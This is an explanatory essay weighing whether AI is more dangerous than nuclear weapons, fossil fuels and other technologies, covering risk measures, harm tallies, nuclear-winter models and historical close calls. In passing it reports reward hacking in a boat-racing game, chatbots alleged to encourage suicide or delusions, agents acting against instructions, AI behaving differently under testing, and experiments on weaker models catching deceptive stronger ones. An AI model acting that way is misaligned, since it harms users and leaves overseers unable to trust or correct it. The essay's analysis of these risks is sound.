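# Is AI more dangerous than earlier transformative technologies?

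## What is being compared, and what "more dangerous" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of making computers do work that normally takes human intelligence, and also the name for the resulting systems. Since about 2023, scientists, company heads and governments have argued over whether these systems endanger humanity more than earlier transformative technologies did. The main comparison is with nuclear weapons, but others include biotechnology and the older examples of electricity and steam power. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "dangerous". Some people mean the deaths so far, while others mean a small chance of losing everything, and a technology can rank high on one measure and low on the other.

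The best-known comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The statement calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Bill Gates. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 other signatories on the day of release.

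The sentence is about priority and does not rank the three dangers. A danger can deserve priority because it is large, neglected or easy to reduce. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, putting the risk "on scale with nuclear war" in its headline. Others have since ranked AI above other dangers. Elon Musk has spoken of a "significantly higher risk" than that of nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Gates was calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near". Nobody can check a claim like that without first choosing a measure of danger.

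### A weapon or a new electricity

A transformative technology changes how a whole society produces, fights or lives. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, add that the change must be practically irreversible, so that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity meets this condition because hospitals and trade now depend on it, and removing it would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons also meet it because the knowledge of how to make them cannot be erased.

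Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy but left most of the economy as it was, while electricity reached almost everything. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy. *Engines of Power*, a study of such technologies in war, identifies them by three traits: they are pervasive, they keep improving, and they combine well with other technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put nuclear weapons on the lowest of three levels of transformation, electricity and the internal combustion engine on the second, and only the agricultural and industrial revolutions on the highest. No single invention clearly produced either revolution. They suggest that AI might be an exception because it is more a method for producing a cluster of technologies, from language processing to robotics, than a single technology.

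Writers disagree about which earlier technologies AI most resembles. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a think tank in Washington, says AI is not a weapon and has more in common with electricity or computer networks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that comparing AI with electricity or the printing press is less productive than comparing it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also add to a nation's power and could cause mass destruction. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. These writers regularly acknowledge the differences (AI is software, private firms lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has settled opinion about its risks), and Hatz argues that the comparison remains useful partly because it brings out such differences.

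The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because breadth and destructiveness are separate properties and a technology can have both. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its worst outcomes and to industrialisation in its economic effects. He expects institutions to cope more easily with the ordinary effects than with the extreme ones.

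The choice of comparison does change the totals, however. Historians can attribute the deaths at Hiroshima to the atomic bomb without much argument. A general-purpose technology does most of its harm through other things. Nobody attributes the deaths in every war to electricity because it powered the arms factories, although the factories would have stopped without it. If we count every death in which software played some part as harm from AI, but only deaths from detonations as harm from nuclear weapons, the difference in counting rules decides the ranking. A fairer rule attributes to each technology the harm that would not have happened without it. Even then, one death may count towards two technologies, as it would if a terrorist used an AI system to design a virus, so the totals for AI and biotechnology cannot simply be added together.

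The popular comparison is uneven in scope. It sets all of AI against nuclear weapons, which are the worst part of nuclear fission, a technology that also runs power stations. This makes it a poor comparison of the two technologies, though a legitimate one of their worst cases.

### Which AI, and which way of going wrong

Most technologies do nothing until somebody uses them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps of its own, such as searching, writing and running programs, or sending messages. Such systems can lead to harm through misuse, where people do harm by using the technology as they intend, or through misalignment, where the system acts against what its developer or user intended.

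Two small cases from the Center for AI Safety's overview of AI risks show the difference between misuse and misalignment. In 2023 a developer built an agent named ChaosGPT on GPT-4, then a new language model from OpenAI, and gave it the aim of destroying humanity. It gathered research on nuclear weapons, tried to enlist other AI systems and wrote posts for Twitter, but made no progress toward that aim. This was misuse, because the agent was doing what its user asked. In the other case, which was misalignment, researchers trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Nobody involved wanted that result or had bad intentions, which is why misalignment calls for different precautions from misuse.

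Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI may not need to reach that point to be very dangerous, but claims about present systems rest on different evidence from claims about systems that surpass people. Harms from present systems are on record. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes well-documented use of AI in scams, blackmail and cyberattacks. The evidence about systems that surpass people consists of arguments, experiments on weaker systems, and forecasts. The 2023 press release attributed the extinction risk to "advanced, future AI systems" and treated the harms that AI already causes separately. A sceptic therefore can't answer the statement by pointing to the modest death toll of existing chatbots, and fear of superintelligence doesn't show that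 those chatbots are worse than hydrogen bombs.

The line between the two is blurred, because AI does not overtake people at everything at once. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had argued earlier that AI well short of human level could permanently change policing through mass surveillance, or war through swarms of armed drones. The danger may therefore grow with each new capability rather than begin on a single date.

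### Four measures of danger

*Realised harm* is the deaths and damage that a technology has already caused. It is the only one of the four measures based on counting.

A technology's *expected harm* is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, or p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … for harms h₁, h₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. By this measure, the certain loss of ten lives is as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million.

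*The probability of a global catastrophe* is the chance of an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. This threshold comes from the main forecasting studies. With a world population of 8.2 billion, it means more than 820 million deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed perhaps 3–6% of humanity, would not reach it.

*The probability of an existential catastrophe* is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, and so would a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Such a tyranny might kill few people, so an existential catastrophe need not be a global catastrophe in the sense just given.

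The three forward-looking measures mean little without a time period. A 1% chance of catastrophe per year amounts to about a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), far higher than a 1% chance per century.

These measures also help with an objection to the 2023 statement. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that likening AI to the sudden and extreme effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple and invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. This objection is about how harm arrives. A slow harm can cause as many expected deaths as a sudden one, yet never count as a global catastrophe if those deaths are spread over fifty years.

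### Dangerous "on balance"

Calling a technology "dangerous on balance" can mean two things. The narrower meaning is that it creates more danger than it prevents. Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, but they may also have deterred wars between great powers. Biotechnology could produce a new plague, but also the vaccine against it. This comparison is only between harms of the same kind, such as deaths caused and deaths prevented, or extinction risk added and extinction risk removed.

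The wider reading subtracts all the benefits, including wealth, comfort and knowledge. 冷眸 (2026), in *比尔·盖茨最新专访*, reports that Gates told Vatican News that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and also more beneficial than nuclear energy. His examples of the benefits include better ultrasound examinations by rural doctors and advice to farmers that takes account of local weather and soil. The two claims are compatible, since one is about harm and the other about benefit. But to combine them into one verdict, somebody must decide how much prosperity would justify, say, an extra 1% chance of extinction, and no measurement can settle that.

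When we ask whether AI endangers humanity more than earlier inventions, a technology's benefits count mainly where they reduce some other danger. Its other benefits matter when deciding whether to build it at all, and a society might sensibly accept the more dangerous of two technologies for those benefits.

### Three invented technologies

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the measure. Suppose the world population stays at 8.2 billion for a century and three technologies are in use. Technology A is certain to kill 1.2 million people every year. Technology B has a 4% chance over the century of causing one disaster that kills just over 10% of humanity. Technology C has a 1% chance over the century of killing everyone. B and C do no other harm.

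| Invented technology | Expected deaths over the century | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 million | 0% | 0% |
| B | about 33 million | 4% | 0% |
| C | 82 million | 1% | 1% |

A is the most dangerous by expected deaths, B by the chance of a global catastrophe and C by the chance of extinction. A would also rank first by realised harm. After ten years it would have killed 12 million people, while B and C would almost certainly have killed nobody, so a historian writing then would have no deaths from which to learn that B and C were dangerous.

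A small change in an estimate can also change the ranking by expected deaths. C overtakes A if its chance of killing everyone is 1.5% instead of 1%, and nobody could tell those probabilities apart by watching the world for a few decades. But A's figure is based on deaths that officials can count every year. Ranking the three by expected harm therefore treats a measured quantity and a guessed one alike.

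Counting the lives a technology saves, as motor vehicles do when used as ambulances, can also change the ranking. If A saves a million lives a year, its net toll falls to 200,000 a year, or 20 million over the century, which moves it from first place to last.

So far the sums include only people alive during the century. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and many philosophers think this is the greater part of the loss. Suppose, as another invented figure, that 100 billion people would otherwise be born in later centuries. C's expected loss is then 1% of 108.2 billion, or about 1.08 billion lives, which is nine times the toll of A (leaving aside the descendants that A's victims would have had). C's expected loss exceeds A's once more than 3.8 billion future people count in full, which is fewer than half the number alive in the example.

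This change adds little to B's danger if the survivors rebuild and the population recovers. If they never recover, B's disaster is also an existential catastrophe, and at 4% B becomes the worst of the three. The ranking of B and C therefore depends on whether the population recovers, which cannot be determined from the death toll alone.

The ranking of A and C depends on ethics, so two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about which technology is more dangerous. Someone who thinks that never being born harms nobody will leave C at 82 million, behind A. Someone who gives each of the 100 billion possible people a hundredth of the weight of a living person will put C at 92 million, still behind A. The two are level at a weight of about one twenty-sixth.

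## The harm done so far, and how little it proves

Measured by the harm done so far, the most dangerous technologies are ordinary ones. The Lancet Countdown's *2025 report*, an annual review of climate and health, attributes 2.52 million deaths to outdoor air pollution from fossil fuels. Health Policy Watch's *Climate change is here and it's killing millions* gives the year of those deaths as 2022. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). Petrol with added lead, which poisons the heart and brain, was sold from 1923 until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling it. The UN Environment Programme estimated that year that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

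| Technology | Deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels (outdoor air pollution) | 2.52 million | 2022 alone |
| Leaded petrol | more than 1.2 million a year | the yearly toll avoided by ending its use |
| Motor vehicles (crashes) | 1.16 million | 2025 alone |
| Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 110,000 to 210,000 | August to December 1945 |
| Chernobyl reactor accident | about 30 at first; projections from 4,000 to 60,000 | the first months; the lifetimes of those exposed |

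On the higher estimate, the two atomic bombs killed as many people as fossil-fuel pollution kills in a month, or road crashes in about 66 days. Ordinary technologies have killed more people because billions live with them every day and value them too much to give them up, while only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and only twice. We can't infer from the bombs' death toll what a war with today's arsenals would do.

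People can also learn from frequent harm. Officials who count crashes every year can see which roads and rules are failing. The rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, while the number of vehicles on the world's roads grew by more than a billion.

Most of these figures depend on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. Death certificates don't list "fossil fuels" as a cause, so researchers estimate how many fewer people would have died in cleaner air. The result depends on which pollution they include. *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) puts the deaths from all air pollution in 2023 at 7.9 million, about three times the fossil-fuel figure for the year before. The rows of the table also overlap. Cars cause deaths through crashes and exhaust, and once did through lead, so the deaths they cause are spread across three rows.

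Chernobyl has the widest range of death estimates. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months in 1986. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 people with the highest exposure. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe, and a report for the European Greens gave 30,000 to 60,000. Much of the gap comes from counting people who received tiny doses. If even the smallest dose raises cancer risk proportionately, tiny doses to hundreds of millions of people would cause thousands of deaths. Nobody could identify those victims among the far larger number of Europeans who get cancer anyway.

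### What AI has done

AI's known toll is tiny compared with these, and attribution is at least as hard. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include chatbots that assisted with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions. Four came from private individuals who say the products harmed them, and the last was a proposed class action over children's data. Florida had sued in June, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

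A complaint is an allegation about one person or a few. The wider effect of chatbots on suicide could be much larger than the lawsuits suggest, or chatbots could prevent more suicides than they cause. Suppose that a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at the world's average rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year. That makes 90,000 deaths a year among users even if chatbots have no effect, so somebody having talked to one before dying is not evidence that it contributed, though what was said in the conversation may be. If chatbots raised or lowered the rate by 1%, they would cause or prevent 900 deaths a year. Either change would be very hard to see in national statistics, which move by more than that for other reasons.

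A far deadlier single case comes from war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The attackers were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, AI-enabled intelligence and command software, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

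How much of this toll AI caused depends on what would have happened without it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic error to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. A human planner working from the same record might have chosen the same building. Armed forces made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. But without Maven, planners could hardly have prepared so many targets in a day, and with fewer targets they might have checked this one. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. If he is right, the software is partly to blame because it sped up the strikes,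 even if it processed every record correctly.

Researchers can compare many strikes without settling the cause of each one. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased as the technology was introduced. Such a comparison is better evidence than a single disaster, but the fighting and the rules for air strikes can change at the same time as the software.

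A broader definition of AI would give a longer record of harm. Social media companies use machine learning to choose which posts people see. In 2018 the chair of a UN fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in the violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, where the mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. But soldiers did much of the killing, and nobody knows how many people they would have killed without the social media posts. Even if we attributed all 10,000 deaths to AI, its total would be less than a tenth of the lower estimate for the two atomic bombs.

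### What 81 clean years show

A technology may be likely to cause a catastrophe even if it hasn't caused one yet. Nuclear war is the best test of how much the absence of a catastrophe proves, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945.

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. If an event has happened in s out of n years, its estimated probability next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no nuclear war in 81 years, this is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The derivation starts by treating every yearly probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the probability of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so we multiply the weight of each p by that amount, which removes nearly all the weight of high values but much less from low ones. The average of p under the new weights is 1/(n + 2).

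The rule gives a central estimate, but the record is also compatible with much higher risks. The 95% upper bound is the annual risk at which 81 years without a nuclear war would have had only a 5% chance of happening. It is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of years, which gives 3/81, or 3.7% a year. A constant risk of that size would make a nuclear war in the next century about 98% likely.

The record is no more decisive at the low end. Here is the chance of a clean record over 81 years and over three years, for each of four constant yearly risks.

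| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of 3 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 44% | 97% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 73% |

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%. But they favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one, even though the chance of war over a century is 10% at the lower risk and 63% at the higher. Anyone who already had good reason to believe the risk was 1% has little reason to change their mind.

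Laplace's 1.2% also depends on some arbitrary choices. Starting the count just after the last nuclear attack guarantees a record with no attacks, and if we include 1945 the rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%. It is also odd to start by treating all probabilities as equally likely, since that implies a 50% chance that the yearly risk of nuclear war is above one half. A standard alternative, the Jeffreys prior, lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. The rule also treats every year as alike, though 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995, and it ignores close calls, which are evidence about the risk even when no war follows. So 1.2% is best read as the estimate of someone who knew the length of the record and nothing else about nuclear weapons.

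Such an estimate can still be a useful check on confidence. NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. Laplace's rule would have given that flight a 1/26 risk of disaster, or about 4%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, two of which ended in disaster.

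### A record of a few years

AI agents that can carry out long tasks have been in wide use for a few years at most. If we assume three years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of one next year, and the exact 95% upper bound on that chance is 63%. Few people believe either number, and they are right not to, because with so short a record the result comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. The 20% is therefore no evidence that agents are dangerous, and three years is too short to show that they are safe.

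Counting tasks instead of years gives a much larger sample, but the resulting bound on risk is useful only if the amount of use stays roughly the same. Suppose agents have completed a billion tasks without a catastrophe. The 3/n approximation then puts the risk per task below 3 in a billion. If agents complete ten billion tasks the following year, a risk just under that bound would produce about 30 catastrophes.

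Judging future danger from past harm also requires the tasks and the systems to stay the same, and AI's are changing. ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it to destroy humanity, did no damage because it was too weak. Its failure is no evidence about a system that could design a virus or break into a power grid. Developers also give agents more access as they come to trust them, so each year's record covers weaker systems in a more limited role than the next year's. Nuclear arsenals changed over 81 years as well, but a bomb from 1960 could already destroy a city. The agents' record also includes cases where they acted against their instructions.

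Leaded petrol shows another way an early record can mislead. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning within two years of its launch, but researchers took decades to establish how small doses were harming everyone else. If AI causes slow harms of this kind, a few years of use would not have revealed them.

### The anthropic shadow

The record has a further weakness as evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) discusses this problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Scientists estimate the risk of these events from how often they have happened. The paper argues that such estimates are systematically too low, because a disaster that had wiped out our ancestors could not appear in any record we read. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody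 could be around to observe.

Suppose a disaster strikes half of 1,000 planets like Earth. It kills everyone on nine in ten of those it strikes, leaving 50 planets whose inhabitants remember it and 500 that it never struck. Only 9% of the 550 inhabited planets then have a disaster on record, although the true chance was 50%. If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance that it kills everyone, the share of surviving civilisations with the disaster in their past is P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ). For any P below 1, this share falls to zero as Q approaches 1.

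The shadow matters much less for the estimate of nuclear war risk, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to remember them. It matters most for the worst outcomes, such as an engineered plague or a hostile superintelligence that killed everybody.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the anthropic shadow does not bias our estimates in this way. The main objection is that our survival is evidence. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, who all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival was far more likely if they did.

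Suppose the chance of disaster on each of the 1,000 planets is either 50% or 10%, and a disaster still has a nine-in-ten chance of killing everyone. In the first case, 500 planets have a living population and a clean history, and in the second, 900 do. If we count being alive as part of our evidence, a clean record therefore favours the lower risk by 1.8 to 1, exactly as it would if the disaster killed nobody. If we take our existence for granted and look only at inhabited planets, 91% have clean histories in the first case and 99% in the second, so a clean record barely favours the lower risk. Both calculations are correct. Philosophers still disagree about whether our existence is something we learned or something we had to assume before asking.

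Leslie's example fits recent technologies better than ancient asteroid impacts. Many people alive in 1945 survived the following decades and, like the prisoner, could have wondered beforehand whether they would. Nobody was alive 100 million years ago to wonder whether the impacts would spare our ancestors. There is therefore a stronger case for counting survival since 1945 as evidence than for counting survival over geological time. For AI, whether we count survival makes little practical difference, because even if it counts in full, three years of survival favour a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% over one of 10% by less than 1.4 to 1.

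## Nuclear weapons: how they could cause a catastrophe, and how AI compares

The years since 1945 provide little evidence about how likely a nuclear war is and none about how many people it would kill. Researchers estimate the death toll by tracing the effects of the explosions, step by step, to the world's harvests.

### From explosion to famine

A nuclear explosion gives off heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat can set fire to things kilometres away, and the shock wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires in the ruins. Radioactive fallout then sickens people downwind. In a nuclear war, these effects could kill hundreds of millions of people, mostly in and around the targets. Smoke from the fires could also cause hunger in the rest of the world.

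The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes how fires from a nuclear war could cool the climate. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a huge fire that draws in air from all sides and sends up a column of hot smoke. Soot in the lower atmosphere comes down within days or weeks, much of it in rain. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above about 12 kilometres, can stay for years because it doesn't rain there and the air hardly mixes vertically. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which carries it higher. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops fail to ripen.

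In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University modelled this chain for six possible wars. The researchers simulated the effect on the climate of between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. They fed the resulting weather into models of fisheries and four crops (maize, rice, wheat and soybeans) to estimate the calories available in each country. They assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Here are four of the wars. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT.

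| War | Weapons | Soot (tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger arsenals | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
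| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the model, the largest war cools cropland by up to 14.8°C and cuts the calories from crops by about 90%. Of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation, which used 2010 population figures, 80% would be without food. All but the smallest of the four wars would reach the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

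The results for the smaller wars depend heavily on the assumption about trade. By the team's figures, if all food trade had stopped in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, about 5% of people, or some 350 million, would have gone without food. That is more than the smallest war in the table leaves hungry. If people instead shared food evenly worldwide, ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest war between India and Pakistan, but not after the American-Russian war.

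The calculation omits some things that would ease the famine, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and food made from seaweed. It also omits shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse. It assumes that all 4,400 weapons in the largest war are used on urban targets, while the National Academies' largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads. The last row is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical war.

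Nuclear war would also do slower harm by damaging the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia over about a century.

### The dispute over soot

Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the smallest war in the table. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot 9 to 13 kilometres up, the climate changed about as much as in earlier studies. When they also simulated the fires, about 3.7 million tonnes of soot formed, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres and soon came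 down. None of these simulations produced a nuclear winter, which is severe global cooling caused by soot from burning cities. The two camps therefore agree about how soot placed at that height would affect the climate, and *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that their disagreement is about the fires.

Alan Robock of Rutgers and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, ignored the heat released as clouds form, and ended the simulation too early. The team's *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) defended the wind and the running time, added runs with more fuel, and agreed that the clouds needed more research. It also conceded that the simulated fire had never become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete.

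A third set of simulations suggests that both sides could be right about different cities. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), simulated fires that burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre had no effect on the global climate. A hundred simultaneous fires that burned 16 grams per square centimetre, and otherwise resembled historical firestorms, sent soot into the stratosphere. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Whether fires in Delhi or Karachi would burn closer to 1 gram or 16 depends on what the buildings contain, and the National Academies found that data on the amount of fuel in cities are poor.

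Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal affects their judgement, though he accepts that the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

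Most researchers who have considered whether nuclear war could cause human extinction think it unlikely, even if the larger soot estimates are right. In the table's worst case, more than a billion people still have food. Australia's wheat harvest holds up well in the model, New Zealand suffers less than most countries, and the worst of the cooling passes within about a decade. Extinction would require every surviving community to die out, including those far from any target. In 2012 Luke Oman, one of Robock's co-authors on an earlier nuclear winter study, put the chance of extinction after a war with 150 million tonnes of soot at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. His estimate is one expert's judgement, and it doesn't cover a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

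### Three close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, talked him out of it. Other accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

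On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it.

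It is hard to say how near any of these incidents came to war. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and Soviet ground radar would have shown no missiles. But the story of B-59 became widely known only in 2002, so worse cases may still be undisclosed. In all three incidents, a person had time to doubt the evidence, and doing nothing was enough to prevent a launch.

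### The fear of igniting the air

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to consider whether testing it would kill everyone. In 1942 a small group met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world.

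In Horgan's interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile made a first calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did a fuller calculation at Los Alamos, which he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out in a classified report, LA-602, in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test.

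The three physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, because burning can spread only if the gain is faster. The air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which emit X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists defined a safety factor as the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, so ignition requires a factor below 1. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that all the energy released, 17.7 million electronvolts per fusion, stayed in the air.

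Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, though the factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency. That would release more than 500 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. The physicists added that electrons in such a large fireball would also lose energy by colliding with light, making ignition even harder.

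This was strong evidence against ignition, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the three ended by recommending further work. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the measurements, without telling the experimenters directly what they were for. The results showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, but by then several countries had already exploded bombs in the open air.

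A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of its lithium fuel. Suppose a safety calculation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening if there is such an error. The risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, even if the calculated risk is far lower.

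Physics also could not determine how much risk was acceptable. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition was above about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. But if Compton did set that limit, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, almost none of whom knew about the project.

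### Could a calculation settle a fear about AI?

The physicists could answer Teller because his fear concerned one process that obeys known laws. Without predicting it exactly, they could overestimate every energy gain and show that the losses were still larger. Nobody has equations that predict from an AI system's training what it will do once it surpasses people. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, whereas testing doesn't change how nitrogen nuclei collide.

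In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced system. He and three colleagues had used simple games to measure how often weaker AI systems catch stronger ones that try to deceive them. Such experiments can show how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. But extending the results to a superintelligence means assuming that the trend continues far beyond any system tested, and no physical law supports that assumption.

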